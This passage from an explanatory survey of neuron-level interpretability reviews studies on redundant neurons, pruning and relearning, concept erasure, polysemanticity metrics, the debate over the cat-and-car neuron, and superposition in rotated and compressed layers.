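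In *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) studied graph networks, which process items joined by links, such as the atoms in a molecule. In a network that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations, at least three neurons detected nearly the same thing, a group of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms. The researchers found that removing neurons was a poor way to measure their importance because so many were redundant.

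The best way to detect overlap is to remove neurons in every possible combination, which is practical for small groups. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) did this for six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, each in a different layer, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". They silenced nearly all the other feed-forward neurons in those layers and tested all 64 subsets of the six on 100 prompts. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero if the next-token probabilities stay the same and rises as they change.

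| Neurons kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only the strongest (layer 14) | 0.68 |
| Only the strongest and the layer 5 neuron | 0.07 |
| All except those two | 0.65 |
| All except those two and the layer 12 neuron | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Shilov and colleagues describe the six neurons as doing "redundant voting", in which they make unequal but partly interchangeable contributions. The strongest neuron does worse alone than with others, so they aren't exact copies, but the group still works without any one of them. A researcher who removed one neuron at a time would therefore conclude that none of the six matters.

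Not every group is redundant. In another group, which helps the model copy names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of groups of 12 neurons in three small language models. The models answered two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" (Scar). Yavuz then replaced the 12 neurons' activations with those from a simpler question, such as "Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?" (Simba). This made the model prefer the simpler question's answer in 28 of 32 cases.

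The change rarely needed all 12 neurons. The smallest subset that could produce it had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each produce the change, so a group of neurons that changes an answer is not necessarily the only one that can. Such pairs were more common when the model was less sure of its original answer, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data.

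Another experiment by Yavuz shows a problem with zeroing neurons. In a model answering questions about capital cities, zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the correct answer's lead by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from other capital-city questions had almost no effect. The neurons were nearly constant across the questions, so zeroing them removed a constant signal the model needed, not information about a particular city. Comparing the result with the effect of zeroing random neurons would not have revealed this.

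*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the connections that four language models use to represent whether something is alive, removed them and searched for a backup, meaning other connections that could replace them. It found no strong, compact backup in any of the models, though the search could have missed one spread over many more connections.

### Similar meaning and interchangeable function

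Researchers often look for redundancy by comparing what neurons respond to. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) collect the picture patches that activate a neuron most. A model such as CLIP, which represents pictures and text in a shared space, turns each patch into a list of numbers. The average of these lists, θₖ, summarises the meaning of neuron k. The similarity of two neurons is the cosine of the angle between their averages, and the redundancy of a set of m neurons is each neuron's similarity to its closest match, averaged over the set:

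sim(k, j) = θₖ · θⱼ / (‖θₖ‖ ‖θⱼ‖)

redundancy = (1/m) Σₖ max sim(k, j), with the maximum taken over all j ≠ k

Suppose neurons A and B have a similarity of 0.9, A and C have 0.3, and B and C have 0.2. The closest matches are 0.9 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.3 for C, so the redundancy is their average, 0.7. Because the formula uses only each neuron's closest match, a layer where every neuron has one near-duplicate can score as high as a layer where every neuron has fifty.

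Dreyer and colleagues warn that semantic redundancy need not mean functional redundancy. The stripes of a zebra and a striped boarfish look alike, so neurons that detect them may have similar averages. But a network that has to tell the two animals apart may use these neurons for opposite purposes, in which case one could not replace the other.

The same caution applies to the more than 100 dog-related neurons that Dreyer and colleagues found in the image network ResNet50v2. The network had learned to distinguish many breeds, and some of its neurons respond to specific kinds of fur. Many of these neurons therefore probably represent different parts of the concept "dog" rather than duplicating one another.

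Research on pruning, which means removing pieces of a network to make it smaller, offers a definition based on activations instead. Santacroce, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters in the Structured Pruning of Generative Language Models?*, distinguish how much a neuron matters from whether others can replace it. Let hᵢ be the activation of neuron i and L the model's error. Then

sensitivity of neuron i = average of |hᵢ · ∂L/∂hᵢ|

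The derivative ∂L/∂hᵢ measures how quickly the error changes with the neuron's activation, so the product of the derivative and the activation estimates the effect of removing the neuron. A neuron is unique unless a weighted sum of the other neurons' activations equals its own on every input.

Two identical neurons can both be highly sensitive, but neither is unique. The network can lose one without harm if the other's output doubles. Otherwise, the loss may change the network's answer, as in the invented example with the copies and the threshold of 2.5.

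A neuron can also be replaceable without resembling any other. For example, the poodle, husky and terrier neurons might share a layer with a fourth neuron that fires on all three breeds and whose activation is the sum of theirs. Its cosine similarity to each of them would be only 0.58. Any one of the four would be replaceable, because the other three determine its activation, but losing two would destroy information. Comparing neurons in pairs, as SemanticLens does, misses this kind of redundancy.

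### Pruning and relearning

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, measured how pruning affects the number of concept detectors in ResNet-50. In each round, they removed 20% of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. After each round, they applied Network Dissection to 2,048 neurons with an IoU cut-off of 0.05.

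The number of detectors and the number of detected concepts barely fell until more than 90% of the weights were removed. Accuracy began to decline at about the same point. Individual detectors changed more than these totals did. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the original detectors still detected something, and about 70% of those detected the same concept as before. This means only about 56% of the original detectors kept their concept.

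This is evidence that the network had far more connections than it needed, but not that it had spare neurons, because Frankle and Bau removed individual weights and left every neuron in place. The network could also have formed new detectors during the long retraining, so the stable totals don't show that the old ones survived.

Two newer studies found earlier changes, using different measures. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) examined the visual patterns that an image network uses to recognise parachutes. The patterns stayed coherent with 10% to 20% pruning, but from 30% onward they increasingly mixed with unrelated textures and backgrounds. By 70%, most were mixed or irrelevant. These results cover only one class, so other concepts may hold up better or worse.

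*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of units, to compare language models before and after pruning. Removing 30% of Gemma 3's weights left matches for 76.0% of the rarest features but only 14.6% of the most frequent ones. One might expect the reverse if frequent features had more backups. But when a feature has no match, the model may have kept the information and represented it differently.

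Retraining can also restore a concept after researchers remove its neurons. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied three small language models trained to label names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked all the neurons by how differently each neuron responded to place names and to other words, removed the top half and retrained each model. In DistilBERT, the F1 score for labelling names fell from 0.937 to 0.034 after the removal, then recovered to 0.915 after two passes through the training data.

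The neurons that took over the concept tended to be ones that had already responded to related words. One DistilBERT neuron had been most active on words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After retraining, it also responded strongly to "Maltese" and "Malaysian". Lo and colleagues caution that this link between a neuron's old and new concepts is only a tendency. Place names had been most prominent in the last layer, but after retraining they were most prominent two layers earlier.

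The recovery is weak evidence that the damaged model still had hidden copies of the concept. The retraining data contained labelled place names, so the model could have relearned the concept from them. The original training for this task took only three passes, so recovery within two is not remarkably fast. In DistilGPT2, removing a random half of the neurons did more damage than removing those most associated with place names, and the model recovered from the random removal too. The study does show that removing the neurons that detect a concept doesn't stop a model from relearning it.

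### Robustness, compression and deletion

Redundancy protects a network against the loss of a few neurons, but more in some components than in others. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports how many neurons had to be silenced before a model that describes pictures failed on pictures of dogs. In the part that first processes the picture, it took 20,000 of 239,616 neurons, or about 8%. In the part that passes a summary to the language model, it took 70 of 9,216, or less than 1%. Using many neurons for a concept in one component therefore doesn't protect the network if all the information then passes through a few neurons in another.

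Some neurons also matter for almost everything a model does. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 language models and found that silencing as few as three carefully chosen neurons can make a model with billions of parameters collapse. These experiments target the weakest points on purpose, so we can learn little from them about random failures, where redundancy helps most.

Because of redundancy, a compressed network can often do the same job as the original. Santacroce and colleagues removed neurons from small language models while training them to turn questions into database queries. GPT-Neo-125M scored 65.9% with all its neurons, 62.3% with a random 90% of its feed-forward neurons removed, and 64.2% when the best established method was used to remove 90%. Because the model kept training throughout, the remaining neurons could take on new work, so these figures don't show that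 90% of the neurons were copies.

Santacroce and colleagues also tried a method that favours neurons unlike the others. When the pruned model also learned from the full model's outputs, this method did best, with 65.7% at the same size. Keeping neurons that are both sensitive and unique makes sense, because ranking by sensitivity alone can keep two copies of the same neuron and discard a less sensitive one that no other neuron can replace.

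Redundancy makes it harder to delete a concept. Gurnee and colleagues silenced one neuron that responds to French in each of several language models. Error on French text rose by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest. The largest model may have more backup neurons for French, but its silenced neuron may also have had a narrower role.

Image generators show the same problem. When Bau and colleagues removed 20 tree neurons from a network that generates pictures of churches, the area covered by trees fell by more than half, but some trees remained. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) silenced all 14 neurons it had identified for "dog" in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the model could still draw dogs. Silencing 23 neurons for "Van Gogh" did remove the painter's style. The search may have missed backup neurons for "dog", so researchers should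 not treat a list of detectors as complete until they have removed those neurons and tested the result.

Removing more neurons erases a concept more thoroughly but causes more damage elsewhere. *Forget-It-All* (2026) found that removing every neuron it had linked to the unwanted concepts erased those concepts from an image generator but also spoiled its pictures. Keeping a moderate share of the neurons that were not specific to any one concept worked better, but keeping too many allowed the concepts to return.

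The damage occurs because different concepts share neurons. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) identified the neurons that respond to each of 40 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. For some pairs of concepts from different categories, up to 71% of the neurons that responded to at least one of the two concepts responded to both. Silencing all the neurons for one concept in such a pair would also silence most of the neurons for the other.

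## One neuron for many concepts

A neuron that detects ten concepts on the list has a concept coverage of ten, whether it responds to ten unrelated things or to one thing that the list divides into ten.

### Five readings of a high concept coverage

Suppose an image neuron fires on pictures labelled "wheel" and on pictures labelled "clock". This table gives five invented explanations and new pictures that would help tell them apart.

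| What the neuron might detect | Should activate it | Should not activate it |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated concepts, wheels and clocks | Wheels and clocks of every kind | A plate, a coin or a spider's web |
| One broader concept, machinery | An excavator arm | A plate |
| A shared form, the circle | A plate | A square clock |
| A logical combination, "circle AND metal" | A coin | A china plate |
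| A pattern without a common name, thin lines meeting at a centre | A spider's web | A coin |

Researchers have found real neurons that might fit each explanation. A 2023 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability papers, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. These inputs look unrelated, but researchers can rule out only the shared properties they think to test.

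The neuron's inputs may provide more direct evidence. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) trace which earlier parts of a network drive a neuron, depending on what the network is given, and use this to split the neuron into several "virtual" neurons with one meaning each. If Korean text and HTTP requests reached the neuron by separate routes, that would support the first explanation but not prove it, because a good dog detector might also receive faces and legs by separate routes.

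The neuron in VGG-19 that contributed to "animal", "mammal" and "canine" may represent one broader concept, since those labels are nested. Showing it animals that are missing from the list would test this. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about both money and rivers may detect a shared form, in this case the word. Testing that requires changing the word and the meaning separately.

To test whether a neuron responds to a logical combination of concepts, researchers need pictures of every case. A neuron for "snow AND NOT tree" should respond to pictures of snow without trees, but not to pictures of snow with trees, trees without snow, or neither.

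The last explanation is the hardest to test, because nobody knows in advance which pattern to look for. A discussion of the blog post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* uses entropy as an analogy. To someone who has never heard of entropy, a reading that goes up both when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix seems to have two meanings, although it measures a single quantity. Researchers can test a proposed pattern by using it to predict the neuron's response to new inputs, especially ones that have nothing else in common with the original examples.

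### Compositional explanations

Mu and Andreas searched for logical combinations automatically, by joining concepts with "and", "or" and "not". Trying every formula would take too long, even for short ones. With 1,000 concepts and three ways to add each new one ("and", "or", "and not"), there are 9 billion ways to build a formula of three concepts. They therefore used a beam search, which works as follows:

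1. Score every single concept by its IoU with the neuron's strongest activations, and keep the b best.
2. Extend each of these by one concept in every possible way, score the results, and again keep the b best.
3. Repeat until the formulas reach the maximum length, and return the best one.

If the search keeps the 10 best formulas at each step, it scores about 61,000 formulas to find one with three concepts, while an exhaustive search would score 9 billion. But it can miss a good formula whose first part scores poorly alone.

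A formula alone doesn't show whether a neuron is polysemantic, so someone has to judge whether the concepts in it belong together. "Dog OR cat" might describe a detector of pets, while "dog OR keyboard" looks like a list of two unrelated things. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) points out that longer formulas also tend to score higher. A higher IoU is therefore weak evidence that the neuron computes the combination.

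Mu and Andreas inspected a sample of units and judged 31% to be polysemantic, but their formulas described only the top 0.5% of each unit's activations. La Rosa and colleagues included weaker activations and found that about 85% of neurons were polysemantic. They divided each neuron's non-zero activations into ranges, from the weakest to the strongest, and searched for the best formula in each range. They also scored formulas by IoU, but counted a position as active only if its activation lay within the range.

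Much of this increase could arise because there are more labels to judge. If a neuron has five ranges, and each independently has a 31% chance of looking polysemantic, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. Real ranges are not independent, so this comparison is rough, but it shows that the higher figure is possible even if weak activations are no more mixed than strong ones.

Whether to include the weak activations depends on the purpose. La Rosa and colleagues found that image networks use several activation ranges when making decisions, so a description based only on the top 0.5% of activations leaves out part of what the neuron does. They also report "unspecialised" activations, which don't indicate any particular concept. A label for a range of these activations may reflect which concepts are common in the dataset more than what the neuron does.

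### Activation ranges in language models

Two concepts that share a neuron may still activate it to different degrees. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues studied this in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), using BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B and texts labelled by topic, sentiment or emotion. They define a neuron as a single entry in the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next.

One study selected the 30% of neurons with the highest activations for each class of text, and called a neuron polysemantic if it was selected for more than one class. In GPT-2, the selections for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%, compared with no more than about 30% for two random selections. This overlap is evidence that the two classes share neurons, but not that those neurons have unrelated meanings. A neuron that responds to film reviews in general would appear in both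 selections, and so would one that is highly active on all text.

Haider and colleagues then looked at how strongly each class activated the same neuron. The activations for one class usually formed something close to a bell curve, and the curves for different classes often had different centres. They assigned each concept c a range around its own centre:

range for c = [μ − τσ, μ + τσ]

Here μ is the neuron's mean activation on texts with the concept, σ is the standard deviation, and τ sets the width. Suppose concept A has a mean of 0, concept B has a mean of 3, both have a standard deviation of 1, and τ is 1.5. The range for A runs from −1.5 to 1.5 and contains 87% of A's activations but only 7% of B's. If B's mean were 1, the same range would contain 69% of B's activations, and an edit within it would affect B almost as much as A.

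In tests that tried to erase one concept, changing the neuron only within that concept's range damaged other concepts less than masking the whole neuron did, by up to 25 percentage points across the models and up to 14 for Llama. This supports the claim that the ranges are useful for editing, but the separation between them varied. It was clearest for the neurons with the highest activations, while some polysemantic neurons had ranges that overlapped completely. In GPT-2, the concepts overlapped substantially in the early layers, and distinct ranges began to appear around the fifth or sixth of its 12 layers.

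A neuron's different activation ranges may still represent a single concept. Llama neuron 1525 activated at typical levels on technology news about microprocessors. Its lower range included technology stories with a link to sport or world affairs, and its upper range included stories about subscription plans and phone contracts. The neuron could encode several topics at different activation levels, or it could encode one scale, such as how closely a text concerns commercial technology. Testing it on new texts that vary this property while keeping the topic fixed would help to decide between the two.

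A range of activations is also harder for the network to use than for a researcher. A later ReLU neuron multiplies this activation by a weight, so it can respond more as the activation rises or more as it falls, but it can't respond only to a middle range using this input alone. That takes several later neurons or help from other inputs. Separate ranges therefore show that the concepts can be distinguished, but they don't show that later layers distinguish them this way.

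### The Polysemanticity Index

Some researchers have tried to measure polysemanticity directly, without first counting concepts on a list. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, look for separate groups among the picture patches that activate a neuron most. For each neuron, they turn 50 patches into lists of numbers with CLIP, as SemanticLens does, group similar patches into two to five clusters, and calculate three scores:

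- **Separation (S)** measures how distinct the clusters are. If a is a patch's average distance to the others in its cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster, the patch scores (b − a) / max(a, b). S is the average over all patches, for the number of clusters that gives the highest value.
- **Class alignment (Q)** measures how well the clusters match the pictures' class labels, by their normalised mutual information. It is 1 if the two groupings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.
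- **Nameability (D)**, which Gupta and Kumar call distinctness, compares each cluster's average patch with 1,602 short text prompts. The score is the gap between the best and second-best match, averaged over the clusters.

Each score needs a baseline, because even meaningless data can produce clusters. Gupta and Kumar calculate each score on 20 randomised versions of the data, express the real score in standard deviations above the random average, and convert the result to a number between 0 and 1 with a logistic function, so that a chance-level score becomes 0.5. The index is the product of the three:

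PSI = Ŝ × Q̂ × D̂

The score is the product of three parts, so a neuron needs to do fairly well on all of them to score high. A neuron at chance level on all three scores 0.5³, or 0.125, and one that is two standard deviations above chance on each scores about 0.68.

In ResNet-50, the median neuron in layer 4, the last of the network's four main blocks, scored higher than at least three quarters of the neurons in layer 3. One high-scoring neuron in layer 4 had a 54/46 split between column-like structures and foliage. Another layer 4 neuron, which responded consistently to dog faces, scored lower.

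Gupta and Kumar conclude that polysemanticity increases with depth. Another explanation is that Q and D are higher for clusters that match class labels and common names. The high-scoring neurons in layer 3 respond to textures and simple patterns, such as stripes and lattices, which occur in many classes. Those in layer 4 respond to things like dog faces and car wheels. A layer 3 neuron that mixed two unnamed textures could be as polysemantic as a layer 4 neuron and still score lower.

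D also compares each cluster with possible names, but doesn't check whether two clusters have different names. A neuron whose patches form one cluster of huskies and one of poodles could score well on all three parts, although "dog" describes both clusters.

The baseline for S is doubtful for a different reason. Gupta and Kumar randomise the patches by rotating all their number lists together, which leaves the distances between patches unchanged. S depends only on those distances, so it should be the same after rotation, apart from small variations in how the clustering algorithm runs. Yet the reported baseline separates real neurons in layer 4 from random data perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. Shuffling the patches among neurons would be a more convincing control.

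Rankings also depend on the settings. When Gupta and Kumar used 30 or 40 patches instead of 50, the correlation with the original ranking was only about 0.4. A different text encoder gave D scores that correlated at about 0.21 with the original scores. The index may be useful for choosing neurons to inspect, but these correlations are too low for it to rank individual neurons reliably.

To test the clusters, Gupta and Kumar took ten high-scoring neurons and replaced the most activating patch of a picture with another patch. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the neuron's usual range, while a patch from the neuron's other cluster lowered it. The drop is puzzling, since patches in both clusters strongly activated the neuron in their original pictures. Perhaps the surrounding picture matters, in which case neither cluster fully describes what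 the neuron detects.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

PRISM, a 2025 method for language models, gives each neuron several descriptions instead of a single label. It groups passages that strongly activate a neuron, uses a language model to describe each group, and calculates the average cosine similarity between the descriptions. A low average suggests that the neuron is polysemantic. For example, "Korean text" and "HTTP requests" should score lower than "French poetry" and "French news".

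This score can distinguish unrelated topics from variations on one topic, but mistakes in the descriptions carry over to it. If the describing model writes "cat faces" for one group and "car fronts" for another, the descriptions will have low similarity even if the two groups have a shape in common. Conversely, two vague descriptions such as "words in formal text" can look similar even if the groups differ.

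A method that always creates five groups will split even a neuron with one clear meaning, and then needs the similarity score to show that the split was unnecessary. *SPICE* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues) therefore does not fix the number of clusters in advance. *NeuronScope* (2026) repeatedly checks its descriptions against the neuron's activations and revises them. In three open language models, its explanations matched the activations better than explanations written in a single pass. Testing how well descriptions predict activations is a useful check on any number of them, but a long enough list can predict well without showing why its items share a neuron.

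### Word form or meaning

In language models, a shared word can make two meanings appear to share a neuron. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) compared pairs of sentences to separate the effect of the word from the effect of its meaning. The examples in this table illustrate their design.

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" and "bank", both about money | "bank" about money, "bank" about a river |
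| Different word | "bank" and "lender" | "bank" and "piano" |

They took 407 words, each with at least two clearly different meanings, from a collection of texts in which people had labelled the meaning of each word. For each pair of sentences, they compared the activations at the target word. The nine models ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

In all nine models, pairs with the same word but different meanings had more similar activations than pairs with different words but the same meaning. For LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076. Ait Hou and Hwa summarise the difference as a ratio:

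R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (same word and meaning − neither)

A positive R means the word contributes more to the overlap than the meaning does. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 to 0.29 through the layers, which is expected if the model computes the intended meaning gradually. Synonyms rarely have exactly the same meaning or appear in the same contexts, so the comparison probably understates the effect of meaning somewhat.

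Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the later layers do not merely inherit this effect from the model's initial encodings of words. Their figures only weakly support this. They say an R above the value for the initial encodings would support the claim, but that value was between 0.71 and 0.88, and most of GPT-2's layers fall below it. The shared word still affects the overlap, wherever the effect begins.

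Ait Hou and Hwa then classified individual neurons. They called a neuron "sense-selective" for a word if its average activations on the two meanings differed by more than two standard deviations, and "sense-blind" if they differed by less than half a standard deviation while the neuron was fairly active. Fewer than 1% of neurons were sense-selective. Separately, they looked for neurons that responded consistently to a particular word and less to others, without using the meaning labels. In GPT-2, 67.3% of these word detectors were sense-blind and 0.1% were sense-selective.

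They then tested what the neurons do by replacing the activations of 142 neurons at a time with their average values. The table shows how this changed GPT-2's perplexity (how badly it predicts a text) on sentences with each of a word's two meanings, averaged over 53 words.

| Neurons replaced | Change for meaning A | Change for meaning B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for meaning A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
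| Selective for meaning B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Replacing the neurons for meaning B clearly hurt that meaning and left meaning A almost unchanged. The effect for meaning A is less certain, because replacing random neurons produced a change of similar size in the opposite direction. Replacing the sense-blind neurons had little effect on either meaning. In models with up to 345 million parameters, replacing selective neurons changed the output three to five times as much as replacing the same number of sense-blind or random ones. In models with 12 or 13 billion parameters, replacing selective neurons changed the output only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much.

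So a neuron that detects the word "bank" can have a concept coverage of two on a list of meanings. It is less clear how often this happens. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for word detectors, only 6.5% to 10.4% of the GPT-2 neurons previously labeled polysemantic lost that label, which they describe as a conservative lower bound. The study also examined only words with several meanings, and a shared word cannot explain a neuron that responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests.

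### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image network that Google introduced in 2014. The neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's introductory article *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual view that, as far as anyone can tell, the two share no underlying feature.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they do. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the neuron famous. His new explanation is that the neuron detects a V shape, which appears both in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle.

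This explanation correctly predicts how the neuron responds to several other pictures. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a pool table's corner and a bullet train's nose also activate it, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. A list of only cats and cars would have given no reason to expect the response to the pool table. A more demanding test would use many plain V shapes, along with cat faces and car fronts altered to remove the V. If the altered pictures still activated the neuron strongly, "V shape" would be only part of the explanation.

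Cammarata believes that many neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts arise through "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one pattern and extends step by step to related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last patterns would call the neuron polysemantic.

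In other cases, a neuron seems to respond to unrelated concepts only because the observer can't read some of the text it fires on. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and encoded web addresses. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, they turned out to contain "pr" words too.

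The essay also gives estimates for whole models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In GPT-2 XL, Cammarata judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. A 2023 project that Cammarata led at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons.

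With 500 neurons, the sampling error on the 70% figure is about four percentage points, so chance cannot explain the increase, but different standards might. As thezvi points out, the 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models and methods, so they are not directly comparable. Counting poles separately also affects the result. If a neuron's activation rises for one concept and falls for an unrelated one, each pole responds to one concept, but the neuron has a concept coverage of two if both directions count as detection.

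Even on Cammarata's account, some of the mixing in InceptionV1 was real. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, which Cammarata attributes partly to architectural problems that overloaded the later layers and partly to weak tools. After later improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If these judgements hold up, polysemanticity depends heavily on a network's architecture.

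### Evidence from what neurons write

Another way to judge whether a neuron has one function is to look at its effect on the output. In these language models, a neuron in a feed-forward layer adds one fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the information that later layers receive. If two very different inputs activate the neuron with the same sign, it changes that information in the same direction both times.

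*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" both when the model is answering a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is answering one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the inputs that activate the neuron does not mention "John". Judged by its inputs, the neuron seems to combine computer security with the Bible, but its output has one clear interpretation.

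Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This finding is about what a neuron adds in a particular case. A neuron that adds only one concept each time may still respond to many kinds of input, so the finding doesn't show that 99% of neurons detect only one concept.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, supports Cammarata's more general claim. It concludes that neurons in language models are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. It also discusses a neuron for "Colorado" with a rare second mode for "tornado". The words share an ending, so this could be another case of shared form, or the neuron could represent two concepts whose names happen to look alike.

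### The case against one coherent pattern

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to Nanda.

This objection is strongest for chains such as "iy" to "do it yourself". Almost any two concepts can be connected through enough intermediate steps, so a connection found after seeing what the neuron fires on is weak evidence that the neuron has one meaning. The description also has to say where the chain stops. A reader told only that the neuron detects "iy" would not expect it to fire on "do it yourself", but if the description were widened to anything related to "iy", the reader could not tell which inputs would leave it inactive.

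A controlled comparison would help settle the dispute. Researchers could create artificial sets by combining the top examples from two randomly chosen neurons, shuffle these among sets from single neurons, and ask people or language models to find one pattern in each set. If convincing patterns turned up nearly as often in the artificial sets, finding one for a real neuron would be weak evidence that it represents a single concept. Researchers could then use each description to predict activations on new inputs, including inputs that activate the neuron weakly and inputs that almost match the pattern.

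Nanda also doubts that understanding part of what a neuron does guarantees a complete picture of the model. A neuron that responds to pointed objects might have a different role when it fires with another neuron. Even a perfect description of every neuron's inputs would not show how later layers combine the neurons' outputs.

The V-shape example is good evidence that researchers sometimes called a neuron polysemantic too early. The audits suggest that this mistake was common, but they depend on judgements about how broad one meaning can be. Naming the pattern also doesn't change the concept coverage, because the neuron still responds to cats and cars and counts as a detector of both if it passes the threshold for each.

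### Reading and editing a polysemantic neuron

If a neuron responds to unrelated concepts, its activation alone does not reveal which one is present. Suppose a neuron fires on all Korean text, all HTTP requests and nothing else. If 1% of a dataset is Korean text and 3% is HTTP requests, only a quarter of the neuron's firings are on Korean text. Reading several neurons together can resolve the ambiguity, as with the "social security" neurons. Anyone tracing a computation through the neuron also has to work out which of its meanings matters for a given input.

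Editing has a similar problem, since setting the neuron to zero would affect both concepts. Changing it only within one concept's activation range can help if the ranges are far enough apart. Otherwise, the edit has to depend on other neurons or on the input. Choosing which neurons to edit may also help a little. When Ait Hou and Hwa changed what GPT-2 predicted for one meaning of a word, restricting the edit to sense-selective neurons raised the selectivity score from 0.519 to 0.540.

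A neuron is no safer to edit when the concepts it responds to share a coherent pattern, although the pattern makes it easier to interpret. Silencing the V-shape neuron to stop a network recognising cars could also affect its recognition of cats. Silencing the "John" neuron could damage the model's answers about both the password tool and the Gospel. An engineer who wants to change only one of these behaviours needs to know everything the neuron contributes to.

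Single neurons can be useful despite these limits. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons based on both what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour.

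## Many neurons for many concepts

A layer is entangled when both counts are high. Such a layer may represent more features than it has neurons, so that features have to share neurons. But a layer with enough neurons for every feature can produce the same kind of detection table.

### A rotated layer and a compressed layer

Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in activation space. In a layer with two neurons, the two activations mark a point on a plane. Each feature moves the point along its own direction, by a distance equal to the feature's strength.

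Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, discuss two arrangements that are easy to confuse. The rotated layer represents dogs and wheels along two directions at right angles, each turned 45 degrees away from the neuron axes. The compressed layer represents dogs, wheels and snow along three directions, 120 degrees apart. These are the activations when one feature is present at a strength of 1:

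| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated layer, dog | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Rotated layer, wheel | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Compressed layer, dog | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Compressed layer, wheel | −0.97 | 0.26 |
| Compressed layer, snow | 0.26 | −0.97 |

Suppose a neuron detects a concept if the concept moves the neuron's activation at least 0.2 away from zero in either direction. Then, in both layers, both neurons detect every concept, so every cell of both detection tables contains a "yes".

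A feature's readout is the sum of each neuron's activation multiplied by that neuron's entry for the feature in the table. In the rotated layer, a dog gives a dog readout of 1 and a wheel readout of 0. If a dog and a wheel are both present, neuron A is at 0 and neuron B is at 1.41, and both readouts are 1. The readouts are exact for any combination of strengths because the two directions are at right angles. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would produce a one-to-one code, so the layer has not compressed the features.

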